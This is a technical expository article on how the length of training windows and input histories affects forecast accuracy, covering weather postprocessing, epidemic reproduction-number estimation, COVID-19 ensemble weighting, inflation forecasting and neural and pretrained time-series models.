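Weather services simulate the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters call the set of results an ensemble, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Ensembles have systematic errors and capture only part of the real uncertainty. One cause is inaccurate terrain in the simulation, where a mountain valley can lie well above its real height.

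Forecasters correct these errors with a regression fitted to past forecasts and measurements. The usual version for temperature predicts a normal distribution with

mean = b₀ + b₁ × (ensemble mean)

log(standard deviation) = c₀ + c₁ × (ensemble standard deviation)

*Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) traces this method to work by Gneiting and colleagues in 2005, which used a rolling window (weather forecasters say "sliding"). For temperature, accuracy improved substantially as the window lengthened to 30 days, was best between 30 and 45 days, and declined slowly beyond that, presumably because the ensemble's errors change with the seasons.

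The formula for a steady trend gives a similar answer. Suppose the ensemble's bias swings between −1 °C and +1 °C over the year, and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. The bias then typically changes by 0.012 °C a day, and the best window for estimating it is about 37 days.

Lang and colleagues compared a 40-day sliding window with three alternatives, two of which use data from earlier years:

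- **Regularised window:** use the same 40 days, but start from yesterday's coefficients and let the fitting algorithm take only one step towards the new best fit.
- **Window plus earlier years:** add the 81 days centred on the same calendar date in each of up to four earlier years, for a total of about 360 days.
- **Smooth model:** fit the regression once to four years of data, with coefficients that follow a smooth yearly cycle.

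Using earlier years adds data and also helps correct for seasonal lag. A training window of recent days ends before the day of the forecast, so it always lags behind a seasonal trend. An 81-day stretch from an earlier year is centred on the same calendar date, so a steady seasonal trend cancels out.

### When the weather model changes

Using earlier years is risky because the weather model may have changed since then. On 8 March 2016, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts changed the horizontal resolution of its ensemble, which altered the height of the simulated terrain. Lang and colleagues chose three test periods around this date. They forecast temperatures 12 to 72 hours ahead at 15 stations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, five each in the plains, the Alpine foreland and the mountains. The table compares the two multi-year schemes with the 40-day window.

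| Test period | Training data from earlier years | Plains and foreland | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to March 2016 | Old version, as in the test | Better | Better, by the largest margin |
| March 2016 to March 2018 | Mostly or entirely old version, unlike the test | Better | No better |
| March 2018 to March 2019 | Both versions | Better | Better |

Overall, the multi-year schemes had a median improvement of about 3% to 5% in the continuous ranked probability score. Lower estimation variance could explain most of this. For a regression with an intercept and one predictor, fitting on 40 days raises the typical error by about 2.6%. The forecaster must also estimate the standard deviation, and errors on neighbouring days are often correlated, so a 40-day window probably raises the error by more than that. At Innsbruck and Hamburg, the sliding window's coefficients fluctuated strongly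 and took different paths in different years, while those of the multi-year schemes were much steadier.

The regularised window helped only slightly in the plains and foreland, and did worse than the ordinary window in the mountains, where some coefficients adapted too slowly between seasons. In a reply to reviewers, *Revision of ‘npg-2019-49’*, Lang (2019) also tried three steps of the fitting algorithm instead of one, which reduced both the losses and the gains.

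The same reply examines Altdorf, Switzerland, the station where the 2016 change altered the simulated terrain most, by 47.4 metres. Even there, the sliding window's coefficients varied about as much in the first 40 days after the change as in the rest of the year. Air cools by roughly 0.65 °C per 100 metres, so this height difference corresponds to about 0.3 °C. If the other errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the shift is 0.15 standard deviations. A forecaster estimating a simple mean would then need about seven weeks of new data before it made sense to drop the 324 older days.

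A lasting bias of 0.15σ adds about 2.4% to the squared error, while estimation variance adds about 5% with the 40-day window. The bias would therefore cancel about half the benefit of using more data. In the mountains, the benefit disappeared, so the new resolution may have affected more than the average temperature. Lang and colleagues caution that other model changes could have different effects. They consider the sliding window adequate when less than a year of data is available.

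### Rain, wind and current practice

In a supplement, Lang and colleagues repeated the comparison for daily precipitation, using an 80-day window to allow for long dry spells, and got very similar results. But an 80-day window may be a weak baseline, because *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that 720 days was close to optimal for two standard correction methods at all the stations it studied. Precipitation forecasts need long windows because many days are dry and heavy rain is rare. The new method in that study assumes less about the shape of the distribution, so it needs even more data. The study trained it on all the available data, 1,500 to 3,000 days.

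Long training periods require a weather model that stays the same. Weather services can run the current model on past dates to create a consistent archive, but *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) points out that this takes computing time away from improving the model. Another option, which takes less computing time, is to keep the old data and add the model version as a predictor, so that the regression can estimate and correct for the effect of each change.

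*Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) cites Lang and colleagues in support of a fixed training period from 2010 to 2015. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), sliding windows remain common for the simpler regressions, while machine-learning methods usually train on long, fixed periods. One exception, in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026), is a neural network retrained every day on the latest 40 days, which had to be smaller to avoid overfitting.

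### Estimating how fast an epidemic spreads

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A common way to estimate it, the renewal model, assumes that

expected new cases today = R × (total infectiousness today)

Total infectiousness is a weighted sum of past cases. Each case counts in proportion to how likely a person infected that many days ago is to infect others today. If R has been constant for N days, the estimate is

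R = (cases over the last N days) / (total infectiousness summed over those days)

With 540 cases and a summed infectiousness of 450, R is 1.2.

A longer window makes this estimate steadier but slower to reflect changes. Suppose a lockdown cuts R from 1.5 to 0.8 overnight, while total infectiousness stays about the same. Three days later, the average estimate is 1.2 with a 7-day window and 1.35 with a 14-day one. The 7-day estimate falls below 1 on the sixth day, and the 14-day estimate on the eleventh.

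The noise in an estimate of R depends on the number of cases in the window, not the number of days. *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* (2022) shows that when daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, the standard error is at least R divided by the square root of the number of cases. For a 7-day window, that is at best 12% of R at 10 cases a day and 3.8% at 100 cases a day. The same window can therefore be precise at the peak of an epidemic and very noisy at its start and end.

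A resurgence is hard to spot when case counts are low. Telling a reproduction number (R) of 1.2 from an R of 1, with a 5% error rate in each direction, takes about 300 cases. Collecting that many takes three days at 100 cases a day but two months at five a day, or less if daily cases rise in the meantime.

### Choosing the window by prediction error

Parag and Donnelly (2020), in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*, choose N by how well each window would have predicted the next day's cases. Their method has three steps:

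1. For each past day, estimate R from the N days before it and calculate the probability of every possible case count.
2. Take the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual count.
3. Add up these scores over the whole epidemic, and choose the N with the lowest total.

An outcome given a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total, and one given 1% adds 4.6. This scoring penalises overconfidence, a particular problem for long windows. They contain more cases, so their prediction intervals are narrower, even when R has changed and the forecasts are systematically wrong.

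Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemic curves to see how the chosen window length responds to sudden changes in R. The chosen window grew while R was stable and shrank sharply after a change. It can shrink this quickly, even though scores are summed over the whole epidemic, because the candidate windows score similarly in stable periods and a few very bad forecasts can change their ranking. The response was weaker when R rose in an outbreak that was already growing, because the case curve hardly changed shape.

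They then applied the method to influenza in Baltimore in 1918 and SARS in Hong Kong in 2003. Both times it selected a two-day window, the shortest allowed. The usual setting in EpiEstim, a widely used program for estimating R, is seven days. The 95% prediction intervals from the two-day window covered an additional 8% to 10% of the daily counts compared with those from the seven-day window. Forecasts from the seven-day window misjudged the SARS peak and underestimated influenza cases at their peak.

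But the two-day estimates of R were much noisier, and Parag and Donnelly think these estimates probably overstate the peak. They also suspect that the Poisson assumption is wrong for these data. If a few people infect many others, daily counts vary more than the model allows, and a very short window can fit the extra variation as changes in R. The method may therefore have chosen two days partly because the noise model was poor. Smoothing the data with a 5-day moving average didn't change the choice.

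The best window for predicting cases can be poor for estimating the reproduction number, R. *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence* (2021) tested EpiFilter, which replaces the fixed window with a statistical smoothing method, on simulated small or fading epidemics. Its mean squared error for R was on average at most half that of the next best method. But the window chosen to minimize prediction error predicted the next day's cases more accurately.

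Very short windows are riskier with live data, because recent counts are often incomplete. Suppose laboratories have yet to report 40% of today's cases, 20% of yesterday's and 10% of those from the day before. With steady daily numbers, a 7-day count is 10% too low and a 2-day count is 30% too low. If we ignore the smaller effect on total infectiousness, a true R of 1.2 would look like 1.08 with the 7-day window and 0.84 with the 2-day one, so the shorter window would make a growing epidemic appear to be shrinking. The records from 1918 and 2003 don't test this, because the method was applied to completed case counts.

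*Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (2025) uses estimates of R to decide when to impose restrictions. It estimates R over a five-day window, as a compromise between noise and delay. The algorithm also divides the estimate by the assumed effect of the restrictions in force, to recover what R would be without them. If that assumed effect is accurate, the same estimate can use data from before and after a lockdown.

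### Weighting COVID-19 forecasts

A training window can also affect how much weight each of several forecasters gets. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them into one. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested equal weights against weights based on each model's recent accuracy. The training window for the accuracy-based weights contains past forecasts and outcomes, and it affects the weights but not the models.

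Each model's weight was proportional to exp(−θ × its relative error), where θ controls how strongly the weights favor accurate models. With θ = 5, a model with a relative error of 0.6 gets 4.5 times the weight of one with 0.9. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have worked best over the training window.

Researchers combining COVID-19 forecasts from several models tried different window lengths on data up to April 2021 and found no strong, consistent gain from any of them. They chose a 12-week window and the 10 most accurate models, then tested this choice from May 2021 to March 2022. The weighted forecasts did better than the equally weighted ones for deaths but worse for cases.

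The problem with case forecasts came at turning points. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it was easily the most accurate. Its weight then rose just as its performance collapsed. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within a few weeks it was the least accurate. The same thing happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

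A shorter window would not necessarily have helped. Nobody can score a four-week-ahead forecast until four weeks later, so the latest scores cover only the shortest horizons. Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight and found that they correlated only weakly from one week to the next, so even knowing last week's best weights exactly would have been little help in choosing this week's.

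Deaths were easier to forecast because they follow cases by several weeks, so models that used case counts could often predict when deaths would rise or fall. A few of these models were consistently good. The weighted forecast beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week, and the Hub adopted performance-based weights for deaths in November 2021.

Data revisions made the evaluation harder. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths, and a week later the data provider moved those deaths to earlier dates. A model could score well against the original figures and badly against the revised ones, or the reverse. Ray and colleagues therefore calculated the weights from the data available on each forecast date.

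Weights for combining temperature forecasts involve a similar trade-off, but with far more data. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) found that longer windows gave lower errors. A 500-day window made the weights much more variable, but was too long to react to a run of about 10 large errors from models that were usually good.

### Monthly inflation

Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, compared windows of 5 to 30 years, and an expanding window that began with 360 months of data, for forecasting US consumer price inflation. They used monthly figures from 1948 to 2017, each measuring the change in prices over the previous 12 months. They tested every window on the same months, starting in 1988.

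The table gives the mean squared forecast error for three methods. The long-memory model lets the influence of past values fade very slowly.

| Window, in months | Autoregression, 1 month ahead | Long-memory model, 1 month ahead | Plain mean, 1 month ahead | Autoregression, 6 months ahead | Long-memory model, 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.154 | 0.134 | 4.39 | 3.17 | 1.80 |
| 120 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 5.57 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
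| 180 | 0.105 | 0.103 | 6.82 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 240 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 8.25 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| 360 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 9.44 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| Expanding | 0.106 | 0.105 | 8.08 | 1.67 | 1.62 |

Lengthening the training window from 60 to 120 months reduced the autoregression's error by 30% one month ahead and by 43% six months ahead. One reason is that consecutive annual inflation figures share 11 of their 12 monthly price changes, so a 60-month window covers only five separate years.

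Beyond 120 months, the differences were much smaller. The autoregression's error was lowest at 240 months, and using all the data raised it by only 3% to 5%. Hassler and Pohle recommend 120 to 240 months and report very similar results for German inflation and for month-on-month US inflation. Studies of quarterly inflation commonly use a window of 40 quarters, or 10 years, which is the shortest length Hassler and Pohle recommend.

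The plain mean shows the opposite pattern. Its error more than doubled as the window grew from 60 to 360 months, because it can only follow inflation if its window is short. Even at 60 months, its squared error was about 33 times that of the long-memory model with the same window. The autoregression is much less sensitive to window length because it starts from the latest figure. In 1988, a 360-month window still included all the high inflation of the 1970s, but this did little harm to the autoregression's forecasts.

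The test period ended before the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, so these results don't show which window length would have given the best forecasts during it. Inflation was fairly stable between 1988 and 2017 compared with the 1970s, which probably favoured long windows.

### Why the best lengths differ

The value of earlier years depends on whether old conditions return. Temperature errors repeat with the seasons, so adding the same dates from earlier years greatly increases the relevant data. For a new virus, forecasters have no earlier years to use. Seasonal influenza falls between these cases. Forecasters have many past seasons, but Ray and colleagues note that equal weights still often do about as well as weights based on past performance. Measuring inflation over 12 months removes most of its regular seasonal pattern, so last April's figure has no special value for forecasting this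 April's.

The speed of change matters only in relation to the noise. R can change overnight, but with five cases a day even a large change takes weeks to detect. Defining the window by a number of cases instead of days would keep the precision constant. To estimate R with a standard error of 5%, the forecaster needs 400 cases, which is four days of data at 100 cases a day and 40 days at 10 a day. But the estimate would then respond most slowly when cases are few, which is when a new wave begins.

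Reporting delays mainly affect short windows. Temperature readings arrive almost immediately, so a forecaster can score a three-day forecast after three days. The US statistics agency publishes each month's consumer prices a few weeks after the month ends. It doesn't normally revise the unadjusted index, which Hassler and Pohle used for the table above. One late figure makes little difference to a window of 120. Epidemic forecasters have the hardest task because they need short windows to follow sudden changes, yet their newest counts are the least reliable.

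## Input length in neural forecasting models

Papers on neural networks often report a "look-back window" of 96, 336 or 720 steps. This is the input length, L, not the training window, which is usually much longer because researchers train the model on all the earlier data they have. On hourly data, a network with a 96-step look-back window uses only the previous four days for each forecast, but it may have been trained on a year or more of data.

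### What a longer input changes

A longer input gives the model more information. A network that forecasts hourly electricity demand needs 24 values to cover a full daily cycle and 168 to cover a weekly one. With several weeks of data, it can also average out the noise in each cycle.

A longer input often means more weights to fit. DLinear, a widely used linear model, splits its input into a smooth trend and a remainder, then fits a weight for each pair of input and forecast steps in each part. For an input of L steps and a forecast of h steps, that makes about 2 × L × h weights. With h = 720, the model has about 138,000 weights when L is 96 and 1.04 million when L is 720.

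The amount of training data doesn't grow with the input length. ETTh1, a standard benchmark of electricity transformer readings, has 17,420 hourly observations. That is enough for 90 non-overlapping stretches of 96 inputs and 96 outcomes, but only 21 if the inputs increase to 720. Researchers get thousands of training examples by letting the stretches overlap, but neighbouring examples are then almost identical.

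A longer input can also include outdated data. Many networks subtract the input's mean before forecasting and add it back afterwards, so an old level can affect the forecast directly. In the first bakery example, the mean of the last 30 counts was 108 loaves and the mean of the latest week was 121. Suppose a network with those 30 counts as input has learned to forecast a value 80% of the way from the input's mean to the latest week's mean. It forecasts 108 + 0.8 × 13 = 118.4 loaves. With 60 counts as input, the input's mean falls to 104.5, but the forecast falls only to 117.7.

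How quickly such a network responds to a change therefore depends mostly on the 80%, which it learned in training. Training would favour a high percentage if most past jumps in sales lasted, and a low one if sales usually returned to normal within days.

### Why the best length depends on the training data

*Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposed a theory of the best input length. It splits the forecast error into two parts. The first is the error that even a perfect forecaster would make after seeing only L past values, and it falls as L grows. The second comes from fitting an imperfect model to limited data, and it generally rises with L.

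To compare the two, they describe each input by d underlying features, where d grows roughly in proportion to L. The features become less important in a regular way, with the variance of the k-th feature proportional to k^(−z). Leaving out every feature after the first d adds an error proportional to d^(1 − z)/(z − 1). Fitting d features with a model of size M on D observations adds an error proportional to dM/D. The sum is lowest when

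d is proportional to (D/M)^(1/z)

If z is 2, quadrupling the training data doubles the best number of features. Shi and colleagues measured values of z below 2, at which the same increase in data would more than double it.

This formula applies when data are plentiful and the model is not too small. When data are scarce, a large network tends to memorise individual examples, and the best d grows in proportion to ln D/ln(ln D). Raising D from 10,000 to 100,000 observations increases the best d by only 14%.

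According to the theory, an input could be too long for the amount of training data even if the series didn't change over time and old data stayed relevant.

In experiments with several networks and data sets, the best input length grew with the amount of training data, as predicted. Model size mattered less, although larger versions of one network did better with shorter inputs.

The best input length depended heavily on the type of data. With a linear model, it was under 30 steps for daily exchange rates and over 300 for ETTh1, even though the exchange-rate model had about six times as much training data. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, so the latest value contains most of the useful information. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2025) found in *LETS Forecast* that repeating the last value beat every neural network they tested on exchange rates.

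### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Majeedi and colleagues also varied the input length of their own network, DeepEDM, which starts with a simple forecast, then refines it by finding earlier moments in the input that resemble the present and averaging what followed them. A longer input gives the network more moments to compare. They forecast 96 steps ahead with inputs of 192, 288, 336, 512 and 720 steps. On all three data sets they tried, the error generally fell up to 512 steps and was higher at 720.

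*Beyond MSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested inputs of 48 to 720 steps for forecasts 720 steps ahead. Its model, OCE-TS, is a version of DLinear that predicts probabilities for ranges of values. The table combines results from both studies. The ETT data sets come from electricity transformers.

| Data | Model | Best input tested | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, hourly | DeepEDM | 512 steps | 21 days |
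| ETTm2, every 15 minutes | DeepEDM | 512 steps | 5 days |
| Exchange rates, daily | DeepEDM | 512 steps | 512 days |
| ETTm1, every 15 minutes | OCE-TS | 336 steps or more | 3.5 days or more |
| ETTh2, hourly | OCE-TS | 192 steps | 8 days |

Majeedi and colleagues attribute the higher error at 720 steps to outdated data. But 512 steps cover five days in one data set and more than a year in another, so it would be a coincidence if all three series went out of date after the same number of steps. Limited training data could also explain the rise. Repeating the test with more training data would help to separate the two explanations, because the best input length should increase only if limited data caused the rise.

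The DeepEDM result for exchange rates doesn't contradict the earlier study's best length of under 30 steps, because the shortest input in the DeepEDM test was 192 steps. The tested lengths were also far apart, so the true best length could be anywhere between 336 and 720 steps.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TA-SparseMG*, tested a small network on six data sets covering electricity use, solar power, road traffic, weather and transformer readings. Increasing the input from 96 to 720 steps reduced the average squared error by about 19%, from 0.354 to 0.287. The averages cover forecasts of 96 to 720 steps.

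TA-SparseMG's design probably helps it use longer inputs, which add useful observations without adding many weights. The model lines up the data by cycle, so with a daily cycle it forecasts the 3 p.m. value from earlier 3 p.m. values. In hourly data, a 96-step input contains four such values and a 720-step input contains 30. The network also applies the same weights to every hour of the day, so it has only about 19,000 weights for a 720-step input and a 720-step forecast.

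Wang and colleagues report similar but diminishing gains for weather data and most of the transformer data. The best length was less predictable for exchange rates and weekly influenza figures, and they recommend choosing it case by case. The influenza data set has only 966 weeks. With a 60-week forecast, it contains eight non-overlapping stretches for a 52-week input but only three for a 208-week input, which makes it hard for a model to learn how flu seasons differ.

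### How a fixed input length can mislead

Many benchmarks give every model the same input length, which favours the models that work best at that length. In tests by Liu and colleagues, TA-SparseMG had an average error of 0.287 with a 720-step input, compared with 0.335 for DLinear. With a 96-step input, TA-SparseMG's error was 0.354, higher than DLinear's at 720 steps, so the difference in input length outweighed the difference between the models.

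The models' ranking also changes in the *LETS Forecast* results for road traffic 192 steps ahead. The first column gives errors with a 384-step input, and the second gives errors with the best input length for each model out of 96, 192, 336 and 512 steps.

| Model | 384-step input | Best of four lengths |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEDM | 0.387 | 0.375 |
| PatchTST | 0.404 | 0.379 |
| TimeMixer | 0.424 | 0.375 |

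TimeMixer was clearly the worst of the three at 384 steps but tied for the best when each model used its own input length. The difference in input length may not fully explain this change, because the second set of results for PatchTST and TimeMixer came from TimeMixer's developers, who may have trained the models differently.

Shi and colleagues recommend comparing models with each at its own best input length. They also warn that improving with longer inputs doesn't prove a model is better, since a model that does badly with short inputs has more room to improve. Researchers should choose each length using a validation period, not test error.

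### Pretrained models

A pretrained forecasting model has already learned from a large collection of other series, so the bakery could enter its sales history and get a forecast without fitting anything. Because the model's weights contain no information about this bakery, the input has to show both how much bread it sells now and how its sales usually behave. The input therefore serves much of the same purpose as a training window.

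Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, measured how much longer inputs help. They tested 21 pretrained models on 23 forecasting tasks, with inputs of up to 8,192 steps. R is the model's error divided by that of a simple forecast that repeats the value from the previous season, such as the same hour yesterday. With h forecast steps and P million parameters, their fitted formula is

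ln R = 0.966 + 0.0429 ln h − 0.3621 ln L − 0.00185 ln P × ln L + 0.02222 (ln L)²

Setting the derivative with respect to ln L to zero gives the input length with the lowest error:

best L = exp((0.3621 + 0.00185 ln P)/0.04444)

The input length that gives the lowest error is about 3,700 steps for a model with 4 million parameters and 4,800 for one with 2.5 billion. For a model with 200 million parameters, doubling the input from 1,024 to 2,048 steps reduces the error by 3.3%, and doubling it again reduces the error by 1.2%. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 steps raises the error by 0.9%.

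The slight rise at the end may come from the formula, since a curve with a positive squared term must eventually turn upward. The formula's predictions also differ from the measured errors by about 10% on average, so it is too imprecise to pinpoint the best length. It is safer to conclude that the gains become small after a few thousand steps, or about five and a half months of hourly data or six weeks of data recorded every 15 minutes. The best length for an individual series could be very different.

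Larger pretrained models do best with slightly longer inputs, while the 2024 theory predicts shorter ones for larger models with limited training data. They probably differ because a pretrained model doesn't have to estimate its weights from the series it is forecasting.

### Input length and forecast horizon

The evidence that longer forecasts benefit from longer inputs is weak. In the formula that Dai and colleagues fitted, doubling the horizon raises the relative error by 3% at every input length, so the best input length stays the same. They preferred this formula after comparing it with more flexible ones, so the result is partly a modelling choice and doesn't prove that the best input length is the same for every horizon.

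Shi and colleagues' theory suggests that longer forecasts may need shorter inputs when data are plentiful, because distant outcomes are noisier, which makes it harder to fit many features. But they held constant other quantities that may also depend on the horizon, and left this question to later work.

### How pretrained models use a long history

For some series, almost all of a long input is useful only for learning how the series behaves. In a first-order autoregression of daily data, for example, only the latest value matters once the forecaster knows the average and φ, the share of each day's deviation from that average that carries over to the next day. But estimating φ precisely may require hundreds of days of data.

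Dai and colleagues tested whether pretrained models can learn such rules from their input. They simulated pairs of series with opposite rules, for example a positive and a negative φ, but made the last 96 observations identical, so a model could identify the rule only from earlier observations. Two pretrained models, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos 2, forecast more accurately with 2,048 observations than with 96 in every condition tested.

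The models didn't use all the available information. For the rule with φ, TimesFM's average error relative to a naive forecast fell from 0.263 with 96 observations to 0.177 with 512. With 512 observations, a forecaster who knew everything except the sign of φ could reduce that error to below 0.001, at least for the rule strength reported.

Dai and colleagues also recorded how TimesFM's internal state changed when it received 512 observations instead of 96. They then added this change to the model's state while it forecast a different series from only 96 observations. This reduced the error by 7.5% on average, and by more when both series followed the same rule. TimesFM therefore seems to form an internal estimate of the rule that it can apply to new data.

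A model can also use a long history by training on it. The same study kept the input length L at 96 steps and varied the training window N, training DLinear and PatchTST on the latest 1,024 to 8,192 observations. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, the longest training window reduced DLinear's relative error from 1.042 to 0.931 and PatchTST's from 0.885 to 0.833. Every increase in N helped on average across the 23 tasks, so for these networks the benefit of more training data outweighed any harm from outdated data.

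Training on the target series can partly make up for a short input. Before this training, TimesFM's relative error was 0.240 lower with a 512-step input than with a 96-step input. After training, the difference was 0.077. Forecasters who fine-tune a pretrained model should therefore choose its input length again afterwards.

### Errors just after an abrupt change

These results don't show how quickly pretrained models recover from an abrupt change. The benchmark scores are averages over many forecast dates, and the simulated series used to test TimesFM and Chronos follow rules that stay fixed.

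Averaging the error over a whole test can hide a slow recovery from a shift. In a 1,000-day test with one shift of 3σ, a 30-day mean would have an average squared error of 1.13σ², compared with 1.17σ² for a 7-day mean. The 30-day mean would rank first, even though its squared error a week after the shift is more than five times that of the 7-day mean. Grouping the errors by s, the time since the shift, would show the slower recovery.

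Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TA-SparseMG has limited ability to handle abrupt changes. The network compares the mean of the first half of its input with that of the second half. If they differ by more than a threshold, it adjusts the forecast level by a learned multiple of the difference. This multiple is the same however long ago the change happened.

For a sudden shift, the right multiple depends heavily on how long ago the shift happened. If it happened s steps ago, in the second half of the input, the multiple needed to reach the new level is (L − s)/(2s). With a 30-day input, this is 14.5 one day after the shift, 2.5 after five days and 0.5 after 15 days. A multiple that works well two weeks after a shift therefore corrects very little on the first day. The rest of the network also receives the newest values and may supply some of the missing correction, but the average scores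 don't show how much.
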